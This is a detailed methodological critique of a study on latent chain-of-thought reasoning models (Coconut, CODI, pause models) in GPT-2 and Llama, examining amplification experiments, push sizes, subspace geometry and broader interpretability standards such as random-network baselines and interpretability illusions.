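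On Llama, the gradient subspace and random directions differ much more in their effect on Coconut. In the gradient subspace, a factor of 5 changed 50.0% of its answers and a factor of 100 changed 79.0%, while random directions never changed more than 0.3%. For mixed-curriculum Coconut, a factor of 5 changed 69.0%, and a factor of 50 changed all of them. CODI's answers didn't change at any factor. The pause model's answers hardly changed until the factor reached 100, when 52.2% changed with the gradient subspace and 68.3% with random directions. Aswal and colleagues suspect that this jump happens because the hidden states are off-distribution by then.

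Some of the reported p-values are too small. The counts behind them suggest that the researchers compared each gradient result with three random subspaces and treated the three comparisons as independent observations. For the Llama pause model at a factor of 25, this counts four changed answers as twelve, which gives $p = 0.0005$ instead of 0.125. The large contrasts for Coconut don't depend on this triple counting.

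Even a sensitive direction may need a large push if the model is confident. Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small push on a concept (a set of related words) into three factors:

$$\text{effect} \approx \text{capacity} \times \text{responsiveness} \times \text{alignment}.$$

Capacity is how strongly a push affects the output in general, and alignment is how well its effect matches the concept. Responsiveness depends only on the current probabilities. For a single word with probability $p$, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ but 0.03 when $p = 0.999$. In the experiments, low responsiveness reduced the effect of a push by 95%, compared with 84% for low capacity. So if amplification barely changes a model's answers, the reason may be that their probabilities were already close to 1.

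### Amplification on arithmetic

On arithmetic, random directions often have at least as much influence as the gradient subspace. This table is also for GPT-2 and has the same layout as the previous one.

| Factor | Coconut | Pause model | Mixed-curriculum Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16.1% / 10.7% | 9.4% / 1.5% | 20.7% / 16.6% | 17.7% / 7.6% |
| 2 | 25.6% / 20.4% | 15.6% / 3.8% | 31.2% / 28.8% | 24.6% / 10.7% |
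| 5 | 48.2% / 60.2% | 43.2% / 14.1% | 57.7% / 78.1% | 34.3% / 30.5% |
| 10 | 65.7% / 79.9% | 52.5% / 28.2% | 69.2% / 93.9% | 37.5% / 58.2% |
| 25 | 82.3% / 84.7% | 55.0% / 47.7% | 79.5% / 99.2% | 39.2% / 90.8% |
| 50 | 84.7% / 84.8% | 56.3% / 48.2% | 88.3% / 99.6% | 39.9% / 94.0% |
| 100 | 85.7% / 85.4% | 57.4% / 48.1% | 92.5% / 99.7% | 40.0% / 94.4% |

At factors of 1.5 and 2, which are closest to normal running, amplifying the gradient subspace has more effect than amplifying random directions in all four models. At a factor of 10, random directions have more effect in every model except the pause model. Aswal and colleagues summarize the two kinds of amplification as comparable, which obscures this difference between small and large factors.

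On Llama, the gradient subspace also has more effect than random directions in all four models at factors of 1.5 and 2. Random directions overtake it by the time the factor reaches 5 in Coconut and CODI, and 50 in the pause model. They never overtake it in mixed-curriculum Coconut, where a factor of 5 changes 81.7% of answers when applied to the gradient subspace and 42.6% when applied to random directions.

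Large effects from meaningless directions are not unusual. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that adding a random vector as long as a typical steering vector did not visibly change GPT-2-XL's text, but adding one ten times as long did. It also found that a vector meant to make the text angrier shifted the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction is meaningful.

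### How large is the push?

The comparisons so far match the two subspaces in rank, but not in how far they move the thought. Aswal and colleagues don't report that distance, but one can calculate it from their figures. Scaling by $\alpha$ moves a thought by $|\alpha - 1|$ times the length of the part inside the subspace. For GPT-2 Coconut on the graph task, that part is only 2.6% of the thought's length. A random subspace of rank $k$ in $D$ dimensions contains about $\sqrt{k/D}$ of it. At a factor of 50, the pushes are therefore

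$$49 \times 0.026 \approx 1.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 49 \times \sqrt{12/768} \approx 6$$

times the length of the thought. The gradient push is less than a quarter as long as the random one, yet it changes 17.2% of the answers instead of 0.3%. This makes the evidence for concentration stronger than the flip rates suggest.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. The flip rates come from Aswal and colleagues, whose ranks and length fractions were used to calculate the pushes. Each push is given as a multiple of the thought's length.

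| Model and task | Factor | Push, gradient | Push, random | Answers changed, gradient | Answers changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph task, GPT-2 | 50 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| Pause model, graph task, GPT-2 | 50 | 17.3 | 7.1 | 29.6% | 1.0% |
| CODI, graph task, GPT-2 | 50 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, graph task, GPT-2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0% | 39.7% |
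| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, graph task, GPT-2 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 43.6% | 100% |
| Coconut, graph task, Llama | 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Coconut, arithmetic, GPT-2 | 50 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| CODI, arithmetic, GPT-2 | 50 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 39.9% | 94.0% |

Push size also explains much of why random directions change more answers than gradient directions in mixed-curriculum Coconut. Aswal and colleagues conclude from this result that the gradient directions fail to capture the influence, but the random pushes are about three times as long. A gradient push of 0.4 changes 43.6% of the answers and a random push of 0.6 changes 39.7%, so at similar sizes the gradient directions change at least as many answers.

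For CODI on arithmetic, by contrast, the gradient push is longer than the random one but changes fewer than half as many answers. As a measure of steerability, this counts against the claim that the influence sits in the gradient subspace.

It may mean something else, though. GPT-2 and Llama both rescale a hidden state before each layer processes it, so at large factors the thought's direction matters more than its length. At a factor of 100, the part of CODI's thought inside the gradient subspace is about 32 times as long as the rest. Yet 60% of the answers stay the same, compared with 6% when the part in a random subspace dominates instead. We would expect this if the gradient subspace held much of the information that the answer depends on. Since removing the subspace lowers this model's score by only 6 points, the same information would also have to be available elsewhere.

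These pushes are approximate because the length fractions are averages from normal runs, whereas here the model computes the later thoughts from a changed first thought. According to Hao and colleagues, Coconut's thoughts pass through a final normalization layer that keeps them from becoming too large, so the amplification shouldn't multiply from step to step. The share of a later thought that lies inside the subspace could still change.

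A better control would match the size of the push directly, as *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) did for language models choosing between facts that hold in different contexts, such as in a painting. Hand-built steering directions did no better than random ones of the same size. A single random direction changed 58% of the choices in Qwen2.5-3B, while a subspace of at most four learned dimensions gave full control. A few directions can therefore control a model's choice, but much of the apparent effect may come from the method.

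The choice of random direction also matters. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that moving a hidden state toward another one changed the output more than moving it by the difference between two unrelated states. The two moves aren't comparable, because moving toward another state also subtracts the original. For latent thoughts, differences between real thoughts from other problems would be a stricter control than random subspaces, because real thoughts may hardly vary in most random directions.

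### What the claim of graded use rests on

The removal results on arithmetic establish necessity for some models, which lose most of their accuracy when they lose part of each thought. The results on the graph task establish only steerability, meaning that a researcher can change the answer by changing the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues infer from the amplified flip rates that the thoughts "retain a *graded* causal influence rather than being strictly bypassed". I don't think this follows, at least if influence means a role in the model's normal operation.

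GPT-2 Coconut behaves on the graph task almost exactly like the overload model described earlier, whose thoughts matter only when they are far larger than usual. Only 2.6% of the length of GPT-2 Coconut's thoughts is in the sensitive directions, compared with the 12% expected by chance. Removing or doubling that part changes nothing.

The pushes that work on Llama are much shorter, at 9% of a thought's length for Coconut. But they multiply the part of the thought inside the subspace by five, and doubling that part changed no answers. If that part hardly varies between problems, a fivefold increase could produce a thought that the model never normally encounters, even though the push is short.

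If part of a thought pushes the model toward the answer 70, amplifying that part fivefold should push it harder toward 70. When the answer changes instead, the amplified part probably has a different effect than it does at its normal size. The rising flip rates therefore don't show how much the model relies on that part in a normal run.

If use scales with a thought's causal effect, necessity and steerability should rise together. On Llama, they don't:

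| Model, Llama arithmetic | Points lost without thoughts | Answers changed at a factor of 25, gradient subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 22.8 | 30.0% |
| Coconut | 21.2 | 16.3% |
| CODI | 21.1 | 23.0% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 2.4 | 86.6% |

The model that needs its thoughts least is by far the easiest to disturb. It can write out solutions, which could hide some of its reliance on its thoughts, but removing only the gradient subspace lowers its score by just 0.8 points. On the graph task, none of the Llama models needs its thoughts, yet scaling by a factor of 5 changes between 0% and 69% of their answers.

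For CODI on the graph task, the binary description still fits. Removing its thoughts makes almost no difference with either base model, and exaggerating the sensitive part a hundredfold also has almost no effect. Some other change to the thoughts might affect the answer, but these experiments show no sign of partial use.

The most relevant factors are those between 0 and 1, which weaken part of a thought without taking it far outside its normal range. Aswal and colleagues list a factor of 0.5 among their settings, but their detailed tables skip from 0 to 1.5 and record only whether the answer changed. The next step would be to scale the subspace down gradually in GPT-2 Coconut on arithmetic, where removing it has a large effect, and see whether the log-odds of the right answer fall steadily on most problems or drop suddenly.

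## Does the geometry of the thoughts reflect how much they matter?

Aswal and colleagues also studied how the thoughts change from one step to the next. In the abstract, they claim that this "step-wise geometry grows more structured as their behavioral influence increases", without restricting the claim to one base model. If that were true, researchers could estimate how much a model relies on its thoughts from how the thoughts change between steps, without intervening on them. The claim fits the GPT-2 results fairly well, but they acknowledge in the appendix that it doesn't carry over to Llama.

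### Predicting the next thought

One of their two measures is how well a simple rule can predict a thought from the one to five thoughts before it. Aswal and colleagues fitted a linear map and a small neural network, then tested both on problems held out from the fitting. The score is, in simplified form,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h_t - \hat{h}_t\|^2}{\sum \|h_t - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{h}_t$ is the predicted thought and $\bar{h}$ is the average thought. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The baseline to beat is copying the previous thought.

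Suppose a thought were a single number, 2 on one problem and −2 on another. If the next thought is also 2 and −2, respectively, copying scores 1, and the thoughts are static. If the next thought is −2 and 2, copying is off by 4 both times and scores 1 − 32/8 = −3. But multiplying by −1 predicts the next thought perfectly, so the thoughts move in a regular way. Copying scores about −1 when consecutive thoughts are unrelated but have the same average and spread.

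| Model and task | Copying, GPT-2 | Best fitted map, GPT-2 | Copying, Llama | Best fitted map, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph task | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Pause model, graph task | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| CODI, graph task | 0.81 | 0.88 | −2.09 | 0.86 |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, graph task | −0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Coconut, arithmetic | −0.66 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
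| Pause model, arithmetic | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| CODI, arithmetic | −0.68 | 0.48 | −0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, arithmetic | −0.71 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

With GPT-2, the thoughts barely change after the first one on the graph task, except in mixed-curriculum Coconut. On arithmetic, they change a lot in every model with a feedback loop.

The fitted scores are lower than they could be. Copying is itself a linear map, so with enough data the best linear map should do at least as well as copying. But for GPT-2 Coconut on the graph task, the fitted map scores 0.65, while copying scores 0.99. So the arithmetic scores of 0.43 to 0.48 may understate how regular the changes are.

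A thought that is static in this sense can still change the most probable answer, because the score adds up movement in all directions and is hardly affected by a small movement that changes the answer. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) decoded the thoughts on the graph task and found that the top candidate kept changing even after the right answer had ranked first. The rates of corrections and reversals were almost equal (16.1% and 15.6%), so the later steps brought little net improvement.

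### How far the sensitive directions turn

The other measure compares the gradient subspaces of adjacent steps by the average squared cosine of the angles between them:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_{t,j}.$$

Here $m$ is the smaller of the two ranks. If each subspace is a single line, $s_t$ is 1 when the lines coincide, 0.5 when they are 45 degrees apart, and 0 when they are at right angles. The floor and a wall of a room share one direction, the edge where they meet, and are otherwise at right angles, so they score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that every direction has turned partway or that half have been replaced.

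On GPT-2, the subspaces stay nearly fixed on the graph task, with scores of 0.87 to 0.97, again except in mixed-curriculum Coconut (0.49). On arithmetic, the scores fall to between 0.27 and 0.71, still well above chance. For example, Coconut scores 0.51 on arithmetic, while two random subspaces with the same average rank would score about 127/768 ≈ 0.17.

### Movement inside the subspace

Aswal and colleagues combined the two measures by predicting only the part of each thought inside its gradient subspace. On the GPT-2 graph task, the score for copying fell from 1.00 to −0.47 for the pause model and from 0.99 to 0.78 for Coconut. The neural network scored at least 0.97 for all four models. They conclude that even thoughts that look static overall change in the subspace where their influence is concentrated.

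But each step has its own subspace, so the part inside it can change while the thought stays still. Imagine a thought that is always (1, 1). If the sensitive direction is the first axis at one step and the second axis at the next, the part inside the subspace goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With $P_t$ as the projection onto the subspace at step $t$, the change splits into

$$P_t h_t - P_{t-1}h_{t-1} = P_t(h_t - h_{t-1}) + (P_t - P_{t-1})h_{t-1}.$$

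Only the first term on the right involves movement of the thought. The pause model's thoughts are almost identical from one position to the next, so the second term probably accounts for much of the apparent movement. Projecting all the thoughts onto one fixed subspace would remove this effect.

### The link disappears on Llama

The next table compares subspace stability with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the thoughts are removed. The changes are absolute values, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. For mixed-curriculum Coconut, removing the thoughts raised accuracy by 8.3 points.

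| Model and task | Stability, GPT-2 | Accuracy change, GPT-2 | Stability, Llama | Accuracy change, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph task | 0.972 | 0.2 | 0.863 | 0.0 |
| Pause model, graph task | 0.871 | 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.0 |
| CODI, graph task | 0.898 | 0.2 | 0.623 | 0.0 |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, graph task | 0.486 | 4.2 | 0.901 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 0.512 | 28.1 | 0.934 | 21.2 |
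| Pause model, arithmetic | 0.711 | 5.0 | 0.870 | 22.8 |
| CODI, arithmetic | 0.271 | 17.1 | 0.423 | 21.1 |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, arithmetic | 0.574 | 8.3 | 0.581 | 2.4 |

Aswal and colleagues don't report a correlation, but these figures give a rank correlation between stability and accuracy change of −0.78 on GPT-2 and +0.14 on Llama. The results are almost the same with copying scores instead of stability (−0.78 and +0.01). So on GPT-2, thoughts that matter more tend to have less stable geometry, but there is no sign of this on Llama.

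The Llama appendix likewise reports that subspace geometry "neither splits cleanly by task nor tracks thought influence". For example, Llama Coconut's arithmetic thoughts are nearly static and its subspaces are the most stable of all, yet removing the thoughts lowers its accuracy by 21 points. Llama CODI's thoughts on the graph task change drastically from step to step, but removing them or amplifying their sensitive part did not change its accuracy.

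Each correlation rests on only eight points. If the points were independent, a correlation as strong as −0.78 would arise by chance about 2% to 3% of the time. The Llama correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8, so the Llama results neither confirm the link nor rule it out. The points also aren't independent, since each set of eight shares one base model, two datasets and closely related training recipes. Each point comes from a single training run.

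The correlations also depend on small choices. If the improvement in mixed-curriculum Coconut counts as a negative loss instead of a large effect, the GPT-2 correlation weakens to −0.54. On Llama, recalculating the losses from rounded accuracies lowers the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05.

### What else could explain the GPT-2 pattern?

Much of the GPT-2 correlation comes from the contrast between the two tasks. The tasks also differ in answer format, amount of training data, and how often the models succeed. Each model learned only one task, so any of these differences could have shaped the geometry. Within arithmetic, the correlation is −0.8 on GPT-2 and +0.6 on Llama. With only four points, a third of all possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other.

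Mixed-curriculum Coconut is the best evidence that the pattern isn't just a difference between tasks. On GPT-2, it is the only model that loses accuracy on the graph task without its thoughts, and the only one whose thoughts and subspaces change a lot there. But its curriculum also differs from the other models'. On Llama, the model trained with the same curriculum doesn't need its thoughts, yet Aswal and colleagues still classify them as changing, which they attribute to the mixed stages.

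Aswal and colleagues use a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, calling thoughts static if copying comes within 0.1 of the best fitted map. They list Coconut as the only static case on Llama arithmetic, but the pause model also qualifies, with 0.432 where the rule requires at least 0.428. Coconut and the pause model lose the largest shares of their solved problems when their thoughts are removed.

The Llama stability scores on the graph task are also unreliable because the subspaces have only one or two dimensions. As suggested earlier, one or two wrongly answered problems may determine these subspaces, in which case the score measures how the gradients on those problems change. Aswal and colleagues point out that with so few directions, any change shifts the score a lot. They use this to explain why the pause model's subspace seems to rotate on the graph task, but note that the same model's subspace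 also has a low rank on arithmetic and stays stable there.

Even on GPT-2, it is unclear how much of the turning is real. Two estimates of the same subspace from different problems would also differ somewhat, and the stability scores don't separate this error from real change. Repeating the analysis with the model's own answer in the loss, instead of the correct one, gives some indication of how sensitive the estimates are. For Coconut on the graph task, the two versions of the subspace at the same step had an overlap of only 0.56, compared with 0.97 between adjacent steps. Comparing subspaces estimated from two random halves of the problems would estimate the error directly.

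### Is turning a kind of structure?

A low stability score shows that the subspace changes, but not that the change is orderly. A subspace that turned at random at every step would also score low, just like the arithmetic models whose geometry Aswal and colleagues call more structured. The prediction scores don't establish that the change is orderly either. On GPT-2, the best rule for each model predicts the arithmetic thoughts less well than the graph-task thoughts, so in that sense the arithmetic thoughts are less regular.

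CODI on GPT-2 arithmetic is the clearest case of orderly change. Its subspaces alternate between large and small, with ranks of 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13. Subspaces from non-adjacent steps also overlap more than those from adjacent steps (about 0.39 versus 0.27). This suggests that the model switches back and forth between two groups of directions instead of changing steadily. CODI's decoded thoughts alternate too, and the forum post *Latent reasoning sprint 2* describes more intermediate answers at even steps and higher entropy at odd ones. The score averaged over adjacent steps is low and doesn't show this alternation.

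*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) uses other measures on GPT-2 models and gives a seemingly opposite description. It calls CODI a stable attractor and Coconut an unstable, expanding system. In a two-dimensional projection, CODI's arithmetic thoughts formed two tight clusters, and each move between thoughts tended to reverse the previous move. A model that alternates between two regions would produce this pattern. It would be stable in the sense that its thoughts stay within bounds, even though its sensitive directions change at every step.

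Reversals alone are weak evidence of a pattern, though. Even if every thought were an independent random draw, consecutive moves between thoughts would have an average cosine of about −0.5, because a move away from the average tends to be followed by a move back.

Duraipandian and colleagues also interpret a spike in Coconut's third step as the model branching among candidate solutions. Their measure is the logarithm of the ratio between one step's length and the previous step's:

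$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|}{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the $t$-th thought. Duraipandian and colleagues separately report that the move from the second thought to the third is unusually short, and suggest that this could be premature convergence. That short move is also the measure's denominator at $t = 3$. With moves of length 10, 4 and 10, for example, the measure goes from −0.9 to +0.9. The convergence and the branching therefore probably both reflect the same short move. They acknowledge that linking such measures to reasoning would require causal tests.

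### Steps, problems and what is left

Aswal and colleagues also divided the variation among the thoughts into three parts. The first is shared by all problems at a given step, the second is shared by all steps of a given problem, and the remainder is the change across steps that is specific to each problem. Suppose problem A's thoughts are 1 and then 3, and problem B's are 5 and then 7. Both rise by 2, so the step accounts for 20% of the variation, the problem accounts for 80%, and there is no remainder. If B's thoughts are 7 and then 5 instead, the problem still accounts for 80%, but the step accounts for none and the remainder is 20%.

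Each cell gives the percentages for step, problem and remainder, in that order.

| Model | Graph task, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Graph task, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 23 / 69 / 9 | 25 / 26 / 49 | 25 / 67 / 8 | 6 / 85 / 9 |
| Pause model | 1 / 99 / 1 | 2 / 73 / 26 | 25 / 65 / 10 | 11 / 39 / 50 |
| CODI | 90 / 7 / 3 | 6 / 46 / 48 | 89 / 7 / 4 | 11 / 31 / 58 |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 99 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 26 / 63 | 63 / 33 / 4 | 6 / 86 / 8 |

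They find no general pattern and conclude that such a breakdown is uninformative by itself, though it does help explain some of the earlier results. On Llama arithmetic, Coconut's thoughts differ mainly between problems, so the model seems to hold much the same problem-specific vector at every step, which could be useful even though it is static. Llama CODI's thoughts on the graph task change mostly in the same way for every problem, so most of their movement carries little information about the particular problem.

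Aswal and colleagues tested which part matters by removing each part in turn and by keeping each part alone. On GPT-2 arithmetic, the step part seemed to matter very little in the models with a feedback loop. Accuracy fell least when it was removed and most when it was the only part kept. Removing the remainder lowered accuracy the most, while keeping only the remainder lowered it little. I think this is better evidence for their claim than the correlations, because it comes from interventions. It suggests that these models depend on how each problem's thoughts change from step to step.

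The comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing the remainder is a larger change than the control. The control was to add noise as long as the step part, which had no effect, but the remainder is about 1.4 to 2.9 times that length in these models. The result is also specific to GPT-2. On Llama arithmetic, no single part stood out, because removing or isolating any part lowered accuracy to some degree.

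Two results from these experiments on the graph task complicate the link between stability and influence. The GPT-2 pause model has the most static thoughts, and removing them entirely does not lower its accuracy. But its accuracy falls when the thoughts are kept and only their problem-specific part is removed. Its thoughts therefore do influence its answers, which the removal test fails to detect.

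Mixed-curriculum Coconut, by contrast, kept its accuracy on GPT-2 when only the step part of each thought was left, even though that part is the same for every problem. This suggests that the model's accuracy depends on a thought being present but not on its content, a simpler explanation than the content being spread throughout the thought. If so, the one graph-task model that seemed to link changing thoughts with influence may rely on something more like a step counter than a record of its reasoning.

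The information a model passes on may also lack clusters that match the steps. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* reports that CODI's hidden states group by step along their main directions of variation, but the cached keys and values that later positions use do not.

### Training on low-rank geometry

Aswal and colleagues suggest that geometry could help researchers design better models, and cite a method that already uses it. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) found that the hidden states of a model reasoning in writing lie close to a small subspace. They used 128 training problems to find the main directions in which a teacher model's states vary across its layers. They then trained a student with five latent thoughts to match the average and covariance (how values along different directions vary together) of the teacher's states within those directions.

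With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the student solved 79.3% of the problems on GSM8K, the standard arithmetic test, compared with 61.1% for CODI and 76.6% for written reasoning. On a harder version, the student solved 26.1%, compared with 15.5% for CODI and 34.3% for written reasoning. With the one-billion-parameter model, the student did slightly worse than CODI on the standard test (54.9% against 55.6%).

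These are large gains for the bigger model, but they don't support the claim about step-wise geometry. Shuffling the thoughts doesn't change their average or covariance, so this part of the training ignores their order. LoRi also uses the directions in which the states vary most, which aren't necessarily the ones that most affect the loss. Solgi and colleagues varied the number of thoughts and training problems but didn't compare their subspace with a random one of the same size, so it is unclear how much the choice of directions contributes to the gains.

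Their results on programming tasks also show that concentrated states don't necessarily indicate useful reasoning. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on written solutions reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the energy from 293 to 85 and raised its score on the KodCode benchmark from 15.5% to 32.5%. But training the same model to answer without writing out any reasoning raised the score to 41.2%.

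## What evidence should a claim about an internal mechanism meet?

Aswal and colleagues analyzed the GPT-2 and Llama models in the same way, but found the link between geometry and influence only in the GPT-2 models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has produced many findings that did not hold up. Some were artifacts of the method, and others fit several incompatible explanations equally well. Researchers have proposed standards to prevent these mistakes, but the standards test different things, so a model can meet one and fail another.

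### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scanner measures so many places that some will match the emotions by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar artifacts in AI research. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. But they did not do reliably better than probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Random layers still pass on much of the information in the words.

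Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't help here, because the probes really can predict the sentiment. The comparison has to change instead. The paper recommends applying the same method to $B$ randomized networks and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, so the test can be fairly cheap.

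Some findings survive this test in a weaker form. A probe on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the location of a place from its name. The input embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly but reliably better. The model therefore adds some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

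Claims about latent thoughts need a similar comparison. Llama with no task training had about as many readable intermediate results as Llama CODI, so how often intermediate results are readable is not, by itself, evidence that Llama CODI uses its latent thoughts as a scratchpad.

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or another training run.
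- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by decoding a number and concluding that the model computes with it.

Random networks help with mismatch, and ordinary statistics helps with estimation error. Neither resolves non-identifiability.

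A probe's accuracy can also be misleading because of how researchers label the data. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. Accuracy was 99.9% at first. But their labeling rule counted words such as "wait" as signs of a correction, and the inserted text sometimes contained those words, so a probe could score well by recognizing which kind of error they had inserted. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

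Even the corrected probes gave little control over the model. Pushing hidden states along a single probe direction didn't change the type of behavior at any layer or strength tested. Using eight directions changed about 25% of the cases in which the model had followed the error. This is another case in which researchers could read something from hidden states but could do little to control the model with it. The model may still use the information, since adding a fixed vector is only one way to intervene.

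### Many explanations of one network

Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

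The researchers found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each subnetwork could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's steps and the network's neurons, including matches for both algorithms.

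As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions.

I think the totals somewhat overstate the problem. Some of these subnetworks may differ only by a neuron that isn't needed, and a network with redundant routes does contain several subnetworks that work. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are more worrying, because the algorithms are competing explanations of how the same network reaches its answer. These are also toy networks, and it is unclear how the numbers would change in a language model.

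*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example of how further interventions can distinguish between explanations. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. In normal runs, "only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict the output perfectly. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the claim that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the claim that only A matters, so both units must matter.

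This has the same structure as the two-route model described earlier, except that here the researchers know in advance which interventions will separate the explanations. Finding those interventions in a large network is an open problem.

### When the intervention creates the effect

An intervention can also produce an effect unrelated to how the model normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common intervention methods and found that each moved hidden states away from the range the model normally produces.

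An intervention can put a model in a state outside its normal range even if every number in the new state comes from a real run. Suppose the model's normal states fill a disk of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the disk.

Leaving the normal range is sometimes harmless, because the later layers may not use the part that changed, or may use only its sign. If they use only its sign, amplifying the part a hundredfold would not change the answer, even if the answer depended on it completely. So when amplifying a part has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

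In other cases the change activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive in normal runs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns a state to class A if its score is above zero. They took a class B state and added the average difference between the two classes, which is a common way to steer a model. The network then assigned the state to class A, as intended, but the score came entirely from a unit that no natural state of either class activates.

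The same network shows why averages can be risky. Its two natural class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. The state halfway between them scores zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. An average of real thoughts may likewise affect a model differently from any of the thoughts that went into it.

Grant and colleagues raise this concern about studies that multiply a feature by up to 15, and it applies even more to the factors of up to 100 that Aswal and colleagues used. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and testing it in several contexts, since a change that does nothing in one context can alter the answer in another. They also trained interventions to stay close to natural states. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between the natural and altered states from 0.032 to 0.007, while more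 than 99% of interventions still worked. Such training lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

Removing a model's reasoning can also change how the model operates. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. With written reasoning, the model spoke at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of them. The model had stopped distinguishing between moments, so this comparison can't measure what the reasoning contributed to individual decisions. Mendi and Bent also compared the full reasoning with shortened reasoning and neutral filler, to separate the effect of its content from that of its format.

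### The dispute over dormant pathways

Patching only part of a hidden state carries a further risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in the component of its hidden state for the input 5 along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

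The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from a unit that does nothing and wrote it into a unit that is normally silent. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the researcher seems to have found where the network stores its input, but the intervention created a pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

A similar case occurs in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", where the right answer is Mary. Patching one direction in a middle layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. Patching that layer's entire activation did not weaken the preference. When part of an activation has a much larger effect than the whole, something is probably wrong. Removing the portion of the direction that later layers can't read reduced its effect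 to 13.5%.

The patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, so a flip rate would have missed most of its effect.

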